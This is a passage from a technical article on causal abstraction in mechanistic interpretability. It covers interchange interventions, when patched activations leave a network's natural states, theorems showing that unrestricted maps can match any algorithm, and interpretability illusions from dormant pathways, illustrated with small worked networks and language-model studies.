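An interchange intervention can patch several groups at once, each from a different source input. In a recursive interchange intervention, the source run may itself contain a patch. Suppose the claim covers only the eight inputs in which exactly one pair matches. Swapping B1 can make both pairs match, which gives y = 0, an output that none of the eight inputs produces. If further layers used y, a recursive intervention could copy that 0 into a third run. The network would still have computed every value, but each round of patching can take it further from the states its inputs produce.

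Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call these input-restricted interventions. They define input-restricted abstraction as strong abstraction with interventions on both the network and the algorithm limited to this kind. They say machine learning researchers typically re-describe the activations and then use this notion.

### Translating before grouping

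That re-description is necessary because a trained network's neurons rarely divide neatly into groups, as the "p and q" network showed. Geiger and colleagues define a translation as a one-to-one re-description of a system's variables, which loses no information. They propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system, a relation they call abstraction-under-translation. Whether this relation holds depends on which translations are allowed, which might be only rotations, as in DAS, or every invertible function.

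The class of translations also determines which interventions we may perform, since setting one variable in the new description can require a complicated operation in the old one. After a rotation, setting one variable means changing several neurons together. Geiger and colleagues give a more extreme example, a circuit that computes the answer from all four inputs in one step, stores it in D2, and copies it to the output. Another variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. The translation B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2) turns this into the familiar circuit of three gates.

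To set B1 to 0 in the original circuit, we have to hold D1 at 0 and replace the rule for D2. The new rule depends only on the second pair and returns 1 if that pair does not match. This is closer to rewiring the circuit than to overwriting a value.

Geiger and colleagues nonetheless accept that the circuit implements the three-gate algorithm in a minimal sense, because interventions obtained through a translation always behave like ordinary hard interventions. We can set two different variables in either order with the same result, and setting the same variable twice leaves only the second value. An exact transformation does not guarantee this. They suggest that our reluctance to say the circuit implements the algorithm is about what makes a good explanation, such as whether it helps us predict how a system would handle new kinds of input. If any translation is allowed, almost every network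 implements every algorithm that gives the right answers, as a later section explains.

### How the XNOR network does under each standard

Whether the XNOR network passes depends only on a and b, the totals of the two pairs of activations in the first hidden layer. The network classifies the relations as agreeing if both totals are 0, and as differing if exactly one is 0. If both are positive, it classifies the relations as agreeing unless one total is more than 199 times the other.

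As we saw, the network matches the algorithm on every whole-variable swap between binary inputs. Now suppose we write a 0 or a 1 into each of the four neurons separately. This gives 16 states, of which nine are natural:

- If "both zero means same", the network matches the algorithm on all 16.
- If "equal means same", it matches on only ten. These are the nine natural states and the one with (1, 1) in both pairs, where the two errors cancel out.

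The difference comes entirely from the meaning each map gives to (1, 1).

Both maps fail if we also vary the size of the activations. Start with (1, 0) in each pair, so that both pairs are different and the algorithm gives C = 1. Then multiply the first pair by k. Under both maps (k, 0) still means "different" for any positive k, so the algorithm's answer stays the same. For k above 1, the network computes

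y = ReLU((k − 1) − 0.99(k + 1)) = ReLU(0.01k − 1.99).

This is 0 up to k = 199, so the network agrees with the algorithm. At k = 200 it is 0.01, and the network wrongly answers that the relations differ. The network also fails if k is below 1/199 (about 0.005), which is why an activation of 0.001 caused a failure earlier. Neither failure occurs if the second pair matches, because then y = 0.01k, which is positive for every positive k.

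We could score the network instead of passing or failing it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) defines approximate transformation using a measure of how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. IIA is a special case in which the similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean.

The probability distribution matters as much as the choice of interventions. If we draw k uniformly between 0 and 200, with the second pair still different, the network scores 99.5%. If we draw it between 0 and 1,000, the score drops to 19.9%. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* uses the largest error instead of the average, so a rare failure counts as much as a common one.

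| Standard | Interventions that count | Result for the XNOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Strong abstraction | All that have a translation, including some on single neurons | Fails: setting h1 to 0 should change nothing, but does |
| All states, whole variables | Any two numbers in each pair | Fails under both maps, for example at (200, 0) |
| Zeros and ones only | 0 or 1 in each neuron | Passes if "both zero means same"; fails on 6 of 16 states if "equal means same" |
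| Reachable states, if inputs can be any number | Any pair some input produces, such as (200, 0) but not (1, 1) | Fails at (200, 0) |
| Natural states, 16 binary inputs | Whole-variable interchange interventions | Passes |
| Approximate, both pairs different | First pair multiplied by k | 99.5% for k up to 200; 19.9% for k up to 1,000 |

### Which interventions should count?

The best reason to require agreement under all interventions is that it prevents researchers from picking the ones that suit them. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), which bases the theory on probability instead of equations, considers all possible interventions when making this kind of comparison. Such agreement would also help anyone who wants to control a network by changing its activations, because they could use the algorithm to predict the effect of any change.

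But even the XNOR network fails this standard, and it requires us to assign a meaning to states that never occurred in a network's training or use. I expect nearly every trained network to fail it, since training does nothing to make the later layers respond sensibly to an activation 200 times its usual size.

If we count only reachable states, we test only states that the network could get into by itself. This matters to someone worried about an attacker who searches for strange inputs. But the results depend on which inputs are possible, and for a large network it may be very hard to tell whether any input produces a given state. For the XNOR network, this standard also adds little to checking the network's answers without intervening. The input (200, 0, 1, 0) produces the state that fails, (200, 0) alongside (1, 0), and the network gets that input wrong.

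Natural states are where we have evidence for the alignment map and where training shaped the later layers, and most claims about networks are meant to cover them. But patches that stay strictly within them reveal nothing new about the later layers. If a patch puts an entire layer in a state that some natural input produces, and the later layers receive input only from that layer, they must give the same output as they do for that natural input. For example, the successful swap in the first section left the layer all zeros, as (0, 0, 1, 1) does. Its success shows that the layer stores the two comparisons separately, so that halves of two runs fit together to make the state for a third input. Running the third input would have been enough to show that the later layers answer correctly in that state.

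The remaining option is to choose interventions based on the claim being tested. *Causal Abstraction* treats approximate scores this way, suggesting that we might need a perfectly faithful account for some inputs, for safety reasons, and a looser one for others. We can do the same with interventions. If someone claims that a network computes B1 and B2 separately and then compares them, the claim implies a result for all four combinations of their values, so we should test all four, even if the inputs we care about never produce some of them. The claim implies nothing about activations 200 times their normal size, unless someone adds a prediction about them.

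This again leaves the choice of set to the researcher, who could choose one so small that almost any algorithm passes. It also means that two IIA scores may not be comparable. I still think it is the best of the four options if researchers announce the set before the test, take the values they write from real runs, and include every combination of values that the algorithm's variables can have. The XNOR network passes such a test. The constant network from the previous section, which always outputs 0.01, fails when we make both pairs match.

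## What agreement on natural inputs fails to show

An algorithm can match a network on all of the network's usual inputs, even under intervention, and still misrepresent what causes the output. This is a reason to test the network on other inputs, even for someone who cares only about how it handles the usual ones.

### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a causal model with two binary inputs, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3. Another variable, X4, does not affect the output. So X1 causes the output and X2 is irrelevant. Suppose the two inputs are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

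The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and the output Y3 copies Y2. This would be a fair description of the model if Y1 stood for X1. The post's author makes it stand for X2 instead, and pairs the other variables sensibly:

τ(x1, x2, x3, x4, x5) = (x2, x3, x5).

To set Y2 in the algorithm, we set X3 in the model. With two inputs, and the choice of leaving Y2 alone or setting it to 0 or 1, there are six cases to check:

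| Input | Intervention | Model (X2, X3, X5) | Algorithm (Y1, Y2, Y3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Y2 = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Y2 = 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Y2 = 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | Y2 = 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The model's translated states match the algorithm's states every time, so the algorithm passes as a valid abstraction, even though its output depends on an input that has no effect on the model's output. The mistake shows up when the two inputs differ. On (1, 0), the model has X3 = 1 and X5 = 1, which translates to (0, 1, 1), but the algorithm starts from Y1 = 0 and predicts (0, 0, 0).

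The same thing could easily happen in a trained network. Suppose a network decides whether people are old enough to vote, using a form that asks for both their age and their date of birth. The two agree on honest forms, and the network might use only the age. An explanation in which the network uses the date of birth could pass every test on honest forms, but it would be misleading about what happens when an applicant gives a false age and their true date of birth.

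The author argues that an algorithm can fail as an explanation even if it is claimed only for equal inputs and is never wrong about those, because interpretability researchers want to know how a network produces its outputs. They want to know this partly so that they can predict outputs they haven't seen. If we discover that a network adds its two inputs, we can predict its answer to any new sum. We can't do this with an explanation that names the wrong input.

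One commenter pointed out that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. Given any abstraction valid on some set of inputs, we can construct another underlying model that behaves the same on that set but differently on one extra input. The author agreed and said that nobody should expect causal abstraction to guarantee anything about new inputs. The author's complaint was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the two inputs it covers.

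Another commenter thought that explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs are still useful, because networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on almost all their inputs but fail on examples an adversary can easily construct. Such an explanation should state the condition under which it holds, here x1 = x2. The author agreed that the algorithm's predictions would be correct under this condition, but did not accept that this would make the algorithm a good explanation of what the model does.

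Stating the condition is good practice, but it can't establish which explanation is right, because both hold under it. When x1 = x2, "Y1 is the value of X1" and "Y1 is the value of X2" are the same rule, so no definition restricted to such inputs could distinguish them.

To distinguish them, we have to change X2 on its own. If we start from (0, 0) and set X2 to 1, the algorithm predicts an output of 1, but the model still outputs 0. The check in the table missed this because it intervened only on Y2. An ordinary interchange intervention can make this change by copying X2 from the run on (1, 1), but the resulting input pair, (0, 1), never occurs naturally. If we exclude that state, we can't find out which input matters.

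### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

The misleading map in this puzzle is about as simple as a map can be. Sutter and colleagues show what happens when maps can be as complicated as we like. They allow any invertible re-description of each layer. Their theorem is that, under five assumptions, some map of this kind makes the algorithm match the network on every interchange intervention, including recursive ones. The assumptions are:

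1. We can list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer makes the later layers give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
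5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The XNOR network fails the second assumption because it maps both (0, 0) and (1, 1) to a pair of zeros. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy this assumption before training, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third assumption can fail in theory for language models, but cite evidence that these models can produce nearly any word in practice.

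To see how the proof works, suppose a network solves the XNOR task but keeps all 16 inputs distinct, and the layer we're interested in has three neurons. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary, so (0, 1, 1, 1) is 7 and (0, 0, 1, 0) is 2.

1. Re-describe the layer using one coordinate for B1, one for B2 and a spare, and put the number of the input in all three. The state for input 7 becomes (7, 7, 7). B1's coordinate now determines B1, because we can look up whether the first two digits of input 7 are equal.
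2. Copy B1's coordinate from input 2 into the run on input 7. This gives (2, 7, 7), which is not the description of any input. But it tells us what the algorithm predicts, since B1 = 1 on input 2 and B2 = 1 on input 7, so C = 1.
3. We haven't yet decided which state of the network (2, 7, 7) describes. By the third assumption, some states make the later layers answer C = 1. Choose one that is not already in use.
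4. Do the same for every other mixture, then move on to the next layer.

We never run out of states in step 3, because a small enough change to a state doesn't change the network's answer. Each answer therefore has a region of states that produce it, and that region contains more points than any list can, even an infinite one.

The same recipe works for algorithms other than the circuit of three XNOR gates. For example, we can also solve the task by counting the 1s in the binary input and answering "yes" if the count is even. This gives the same answer as the circuit on all 16 inputs. To match it to the same network, we only have to look up the count instead of B1 and B2, and choose different states in step 3.

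The recipe uses only interchange interventions, yet every swap that creates a new mixture puts the network in a state that no input produces. This is unavoidable because the map is one-to-one and each state that an input produces already has a description like (7, 7, 7). In this example, only 16 of the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 possible descriptions are natural.

So whoever builds the map supplies the algorithm's structure by choosing each patched state based on the answer it will produce. The network provides only the states that lead to each answer.

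### Which maps researchers could learn

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using the same method as DAS. The simplest picked out individual neurons. The next were linear maps, which include the rotations in DAS. The most complex were reversible neural networks, which can bend and stretch the activation space in ways that we can exactly undo.

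The first experiment used a small network that had learned to get over 99% of answers right on a hierarchical equality task. It tested three algorithms. The first compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The second compares only the left pair, then works out the answer in one step. The third just copies the first object, then works out the answer in one step.

With linear maps, the IIA of both comparison algorithms fell substantially in the network's third layer, but with the non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map. An experimenter who used only linear maps might conclude that the network keeps the comparisons in its early layers and discards them later.

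Even a network with random weights reached over 80% IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs. This figure is the best of five runs with the most complex map, so it may be higher than typical. Still, it is well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task, and the network reached it without satisfying the theorem's fifth assumption.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with a non-linear map, untrained models of every size reached 100% IIA. The two smaller models scored lower after training, perhaps because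 training had made the information in their activations harder for the map to extract.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, and even before training began. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect scores only later in training. The linear map's score rose roughly with the model's performance and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

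For the algorithm that copies the first object, IIA stayed at around 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to learn the map, since further tests suggested that the hidden layers did retain the first object. Geiger and colleagues, in the paper with the XNOR network, write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the interventions the theorem guarantees, but this is true only of the copying algorithm, not of the two that make comparisons.

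When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, IIA was low. What the map had learned did not carry over to new names. The maps had not simply memorised individual sentences, though, because in the other experiments they worked on test examples they had not seen in training.

### Accepting the theorem but asking for more

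Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument about rocks, because it produces a match under intervention and not just on a single run. They accept its conclusion. If causal explanation is about control and about what would happen if things were different, then even a contrived map gives a causal explanation, since the network responds to each intervention as the algorithm predicts. They suggest that the proof could even serve as instructions for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm.

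Those instructions would have little practical use, because step 3 requires us to know how the later layers respond to a state before we choose it. And if implementation is this easy, we may learn nothing from a claim that a network implements an algorithm except that the five assumptions hold. An experimenter who was free to use any map and reports 100% IIA has confirmed what the theorem already guaranteed.

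Geiger and colleagues don't think such a claim would explain much either. As they do with the circuit that computes its answer in one step, they look for the missing constraint in what makes an explanation good. If we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs from one network at one moment, it's hard to see what more we could ask for. But we usually see only a small sample of what a network does and want to know how it will handle other cases. We may also want to predict how it will change with further training.

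They give the example of a child who can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If she judges each pair and then compares the judgements, she should also be able to do it with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we would conclude that she recognises sameness only within a limited domain. To generalise like this to new inputs, a network must turn them into the internal variables that its later layers already use. A map "sufficiently foreign to the way the system itself works" gives us little reason to expect the network to do this.

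They cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues as evidence that locating variables can help with prediction. Huang and colleagues located variables using only linear maps, and found that these variables helped to predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, including versions that could defeat other prediction methods. For example, if the task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers, the price might appear in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly speaking, the model answered correctly when it had fitted the new input into the algorithm it already used.

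This supports the view that we can learn something about untested cases from an algorithm. But it concerns linear maps, so it leaves open whether variables found with more flexible maps would predict as well, and the experiment with new names gives some reason to doubt that they would.

### Would more interventions, simpler maps or new inputs help?

To solve the puzzle about equal inputs, we only have to widen the intervention set so that the experimenter can change X2 without changing X1. In a large network, it is hard to know which features to separate, because many features of ordinary text occur together and nobody has a complete list of them.

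Adding more interchange interventions doesn't avoid the theorem, which already covers them all. Requiring agreement on arbitrary values as well would block the proof, which needs the list of interventions to leave some states unused, but even the XNOR network fails that requirement. A narrower set works better here. If we count only patches that leave the network in a natural state, no informative swaps remain that could give the contrived map a high score. We need to allow an unnatural input to expose the wrong cause in the puzzle, but exclude unnatural states here because the theorem's proof relies on them to construct a match.

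Restricting the maps does not affect the puzzle, whose map just reads off one variable. It does block the theorem's construction, and Sutter and colleagues say the problem does not arise if we allow only linear maps. But they found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so these maps may also be partly learning the task. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they offer no principled way to do the weighing. Researchers had the same trouble with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

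It is also unclear whether linearity is a safe assumption. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, using the size of an activation pattern to mark a symbol's position. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a non-linearly encoded causal variable, but that may be partly because most researchers look only for linear encodings.

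New inputs reveal the mistake in the puzzle only if they include forms on which age and date of birth disagree. They help with the problem the theorem raises only if we fix the map before trying them. The theorem covers every input on the list, so someone who already knows how the network handles the new names can always build a map that includes them. A map fixed beforehand can succeed on new names only by capturing something that the old and new cases share.

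Failure on new inputs is harder to interpret. The map may have been contrived, or the network may use the algorithm only for familiar names. We can partly separate these explanations by running the network on the new names without intervening. If it gets the answers right, a contrived map is the more likely explanation, though the network may also have switched to another method. If it gets them wrong, the algorithm may still describe what the network does with the old names, but the claim needs to be limited to those names.

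## Checking whether a patch leaves the states a network naturally reaches

The contrived maps in the previous section work because they put a network into states that no input produces. Ordinary patching experiments can do this unintentionally. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) work out when patches must have this effect and measure it in language models.

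### Why mixing two natural states can produce an unnatural one

Suppose a network's state at some location consists of two numbers, and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Each number is within its normal range, but the two never occur together naturally.

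Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates never leaves a set of natural states if and only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. If the set contains every combination, no swap can leave it, because a swap only produces another combination. For the converse, suppose no swap leaves the set, and let t1, t2, ..., td be any combination in which each ti is the ith coordinate of some natural state.

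1. Start from a natural state whose first coordinate is t1.
2. Copy in the second coordinate of a natural state that has t2 there. By assumption, the result is still in the set.
3. Continue through the remaining coordinates. The final state is (t1, t2, ..., td), so this combination was in the set all along.

If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then each coordinate covers an unbroken range, so the set must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. This rules out balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes. DAS swaps rotated coordinates, so the box has to line up with those instead. A disc looks the same after any rotation, so swaps can produce a state outside it whichever rotation DAS uses.

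The same argument works for groups of neurons, and it explains how the XNOR network behaved. Each pair of activations in the first hidden layer has three natural states, and all 3 × 3 = 9 combinations occur, so swapping a whole pair always gives a state the network naturally reaches. Swapping a single neuron can produce (1, 1), which is not a natural state. If the claim covers only inputs in which exactly one pair matches, only four of the nine combinations occur, so swapping a whole pair can also leave the natural states.

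A patch is therefore safe only if every value of the variable occurs with every state of everything else at that location. This condition is hard for a language model to meet, because many features of ordinary text are correlated. But the theorem doesn't give the fraction of swaps that leave the natural region, which depends on how natural states are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the disc, only about one random swap in ten lands outside it, but if they lie only on the disc's edge, nearly all swaps land off that edge.

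### How different interventions leave the natural region

Replacing the whole activation at one location may put the network in a state it doesn't naturally reach, even when the new activation comes intact from a real run. A transformer holds a separate activation for every token (a word or fragment of a word) at every layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the patched positions take their values from one run while all the others keep theirs from another. Patching a token before the first layer just changes the input. But if we patch it ten layers later, the activations of the tokens after it already contain information about the old one.

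Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, give an example of such a mixture. They asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers, and patched activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10. When the patch succeeded, the model answered 3 instead of 10. The patch carried over the information that the first number was larger, so the model read the first number from the current prompt. No natural run on 3 and 10 contains that information, but the result still shows that these activations store the position of the answer rather than its value.

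Subspace patching combines values from two runs in a single activation. Hindupur and colleagues, for instance, patched single directions in a state of 3,584 numbers, which leaves the other 3,583 dimensions as they were in the base run. By the theorem, the patched state is natural only if the source's value along the patched direction also occurs together with the base's values in the other dimensions.

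Researchers can also add a direction to activations instead of swapping them. In mean-difference patching, they average the activations under each of two conditions and add the difference between the averages to each activation from one condition. This moves that group's average onto the other's, but each state keeps its offset from the average. If the two groups have different shapes, many of the moved states end up where the second group has none.

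Researchers often multiply the added direction by a strength, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that increasing the strength moves the network further from its natural states. This is plausible for large strengths but need not hold for all of them. For example, if the natural states lie on a circle, increasing the strength can move a state off the circle, through the centre and back onto the circle at the far side.

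*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a language model's predictions of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The activations for different means lie along a curve, so pushing them in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 can take them off the curve. When the predicted mean reached 500 along the straight path, the predictions were spread too widely. Following the curve kept them close to the intended distribution.

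Scaling a feature can take it beyond its normal range even without combining activations. Grant and colleagues point to published experiments that multiplied features by up to 15. They suspect that the resulting activations diverge considerably from natural ones, but they did not measure the divergence. A large multiplier does not always make the output wrong, though, as the XNOR network showed.

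Random noise changes a state's numbers without regard to the relations between them. Suppose that natural states of 4,096 numbers lie near a ten-dimensional surface. If noise affects all the numbers equally, about 99.8% of its squared length is in the 4,086 dimensions that lead away from the surface. Even noise of about 0.1 per number moves the state a distance of about 6.4. Ablations, which remove part of a state or replace it with an average, can also create unnatural states, and a later section covers them.

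### Measuring how far a patched state has moved

To check a patch, a tester records a sample of natural states and computes how far the patched state is from them. Suppose natural states are pairs of numbers on a circle of radius 1, and she has recorded 24 of them, one every 15 degrees. She can use several measures:

- **Nearest-neighbour distance** is the straight-line distance, also called L2 distance, to the closest recorded state.
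- **Mahalanobis distance** is the distance from the average natural state, relative to how much natural states vary in that direction. The formula is D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)), where a is the patched state, μ the average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which vary together. On our circle, D is √2 times the distance from the centre.
- **Local PCA residual** is the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, use the 30 nearest natural states and keep enough directions to account for 95% of their variance. On our circle, the fitted surface is the tangent line at the closest recorded state.

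| State | Origin | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Local PCA residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.13) | Natural, but not recorded | 0.13 | 1.41 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | Swap between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| (0, 0.5) | Swap between (0, 1) and (0.87, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Mahalanobis distance fails badly for (0, 0.5). Every natural state has D = 1.41, so it scores this unnatural state as more typical than any natural one. It works best when natural states form a single cloud that is densest in the middle, but here they form a circle, which is empty in the middle. Nearest-neighbour distance flags both swaps, but it also gives a natural state a distance of 0.13 only because nobody recorded that state. The local PCA residual works well for all three states.

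However, details of the calculation can change the result. Grant and colleagues describe the local PCA residual as a point's distance from the flat surface at the nearest recorded state, but their formula takes the smallest of its distances to the flat surfaces at all the recorded states. The point (1, 1) lies on the tangent at (1, 0), so its residual by that formula is 0.

The threshold for flagging a patch also needs to account for the number of dimensions, because natural states tend to lie farther from their average as dimensions are added. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation by default if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2. This would be reasonable for a single number, but if natural states of ten numbers follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them are more than 2 from the average. With 200 numbers,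 a typical natural state has a distance of about 14.

Estimating the covariance matrix also takes many recorded states. With 4,096 numbers per state, we need more than 4,096 recorded states just to invert the matrix. Liu and Chen avoid this by computing the distance in the 200 main directions of variation and scoring the remainder separately.

A better approach than a fixed threshold is to compute the same measure for natural states left out of the sample and see whether patched states score higher. The sample should come from the inputs the claim covers. If every recorded prompt follows one template, a state that is common in ordinary text may look unnatural.

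To detect that whole-state patching has mixed runs, the tester has to compare states at several positions together or look at later layers. A measure taken only at the patched location cannot detect this. For example, if the source run is in the sample, the nearest-neighbour distance there is exactly 0, whatever the other positions contain.

### What Grant and colleagues found in language models

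Grant and colleagues mainly use Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), which compares two whole sets of states. It is the smallest average distance we would have to move the states in one set to turn it into the other. To turn {0, 2} into {1, 3}, for example, we move each number by 1, so the EMD is 1. Even two samples of natural states differ a little by chance, so Grant and colleagues use as their baseline the EMD between natural states and the natural states that the interventions were meant to imitate.

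They tested three methods:

| Method | Model and layer | Sample | What the intervention does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average over all layers | 100 contexts, four token positions | Changes which attribute the model associates with which entity |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 states | Replaces each activation with a reconstruction |
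| Boundless DAS | A Llama-based model, one layer | 1,000 states | Swaps a learned subspace between two runs |

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and then rebuild the activation from them. Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. Its task, which Grant and colleagues call "price tagging" in their conference slides, is the one described earlier, where the model says whether a price lies between two numbers.

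With all three methods, the intervened states were further from the natural ones than the baseline. The autoencoder result is perhaps the most surprising, because nobody was trying to change the activations. The reconstruction lost whatever the few active features did not capture. So an experimenter who edits one feature and then uses the reconstruction would have changed the state even without the edit.

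Grant and colleagues also plotted the states along their two main directions of variation. For mean-difference patching they chose layer 10, where the EMD was closest to the baseline, but they note that the EMD did not always match how far apart the two groups looked. They repeated the comparison with seven other measures, including nearest-neighbour distance and the local PCA residual.

These experiments show that patches made with common methods can leave the natural region, but not how often they do. EMD describes a whole set, so a few extreme patches can raise it as much as many small departures. It also depends on the scale of the activations, which varies between models and layers, so we can't use it to rank the three methods. Grant and colleagues stress that a departure doesn't by itself invalidate the original experiments.

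Liu and Chen compare kinds of patch more directly. In Qwen2.5-7B, they trained DAS while barring it from the main directions of variation at the patched location. Some of the patches that still succeeded had local PCA residuals 2.5 to 7 times as large as those of whole-state patches at the same location. They had selected these patches because a separate test suggested something was wrong with them, so the range is not typical of subspace patching.

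### What the word "manifold" assumes

When researchers call a state off-manifold, they assume that natural states lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface that may be curved but looks flat close up. They also assume that their sample is dense enough to show where the manifold is. Text consists of separate tokens, so a language model's natural states are separate points, and the surface includes the gaps between them. Including the gap seems reasonable between the states for 20 and 21 degrees, but less so between those for "true" and "false". In the "p and q" network, a surface through the four natural states would also include the state (0.60, 0.94) that a failed swap produced.

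Researchers also have to decide which natural states to compare a patched state with. Grant and colleagues formally define a patched state as divergent if it lies outside the natural states of the class the patch is meant to produce. If a patch is meant to make the XNOR network output "agree" but leaves it in a natural state for "differ", that state is divergent by this definition, even though the network often reaches it without a patch.

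Several papers from 2026 try to map these surfaces instead of assuming them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) records activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for concepts such as temperature and colour. It divides each concept's range into 5 to 10 parts, averages the activations in each, and moves a base prompt's activation along the path through the averages. This should stay closer to natural states than moving it in a single straight line, but the path is still straight between averages, so it leaves the surface where the surface curves. The base prompt's activation also keeps its original components outside the main directions of variation, so the result mixes those components with values taken from the path.

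*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) redefines distance so that paths through regions with few natural activations count as longer. The shortest path between two states then follows the manifold, whereas straight-line distance does not depend on where natural activations lie. Such methods have needed activations labelled by class and arranged in a known order or cycle. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learn the geometry without those labels.

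A network's activations may lie on a curve that the network doesn't use for a particular task. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen's activations for two-digit numbers lie on a curve at layer 13, yet swapping the component along a single straight direction at that layer changed which number the model picked as larger. Such a swap can move the activation off the curve while still giving the comparison an ordinary value. A tester who measures distance from the curve would then record a departure in a direction that this task may not use. A later section discusses whether distance predicts harm.

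## When a patch gives the predicted answer through a pathway the network does not use

A patched network can give the answer an algorithm predicts through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output once an intervention activates it. This matters because experimenters count predicted answers as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching a single direction can activate such a pathway and produce the predicted answer, and called the result an interpretability illusion. The developers of distributed alignment search (DAS) dispute both the label and much of the evidence.

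### One direction made from two

Let b be the network's state on the base input and s its state on the source input. To patch along a direction v of length 1, we replace the base's component along v with the source's:

patched state = b + (v·s − v·b) v

Here v·s is a single number, the component of s along v. The patch can change the output only if this number differs between source and base, and only if the later layers respond to movement along v. A direction that carries the variable under test meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a direction can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions:

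- Direction d is disconnected. Its value varies with the variable under test, but the later layers ignore it.
- Direction e is dormant. The later layers respond to it, but it has the same value on both inputs.

Suppose d and e are perpendicular and each has length 1, and let v = (d + e)/√2.

1. The component along e is the same in base and source, so it cancels: v·s − v·b = (d·s − d·b)/√2.
2. Multiplying by v gives the patched state, b + ½(d·s − d·b)(d + e).
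3. The later layers ignore the change along d, but they respond to the change along e, which is ½(d·s − d·b).

Source and base differ along d, which the later layers ignore, and have the same value along e, which the later layers use. Patching either direction alone would therefore do nothing. Patching v, which mixes the two, has an effect because it turns the difference along d into movement along e. That movement is proportional to cos α · sin α, where α is the angle between v and d, so it is greatest at 45 degrees, where v mixes d and e equally.

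Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that outputs its own input. On input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3.

So h1 is disconnected, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries the input to the output. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

| What we patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
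| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
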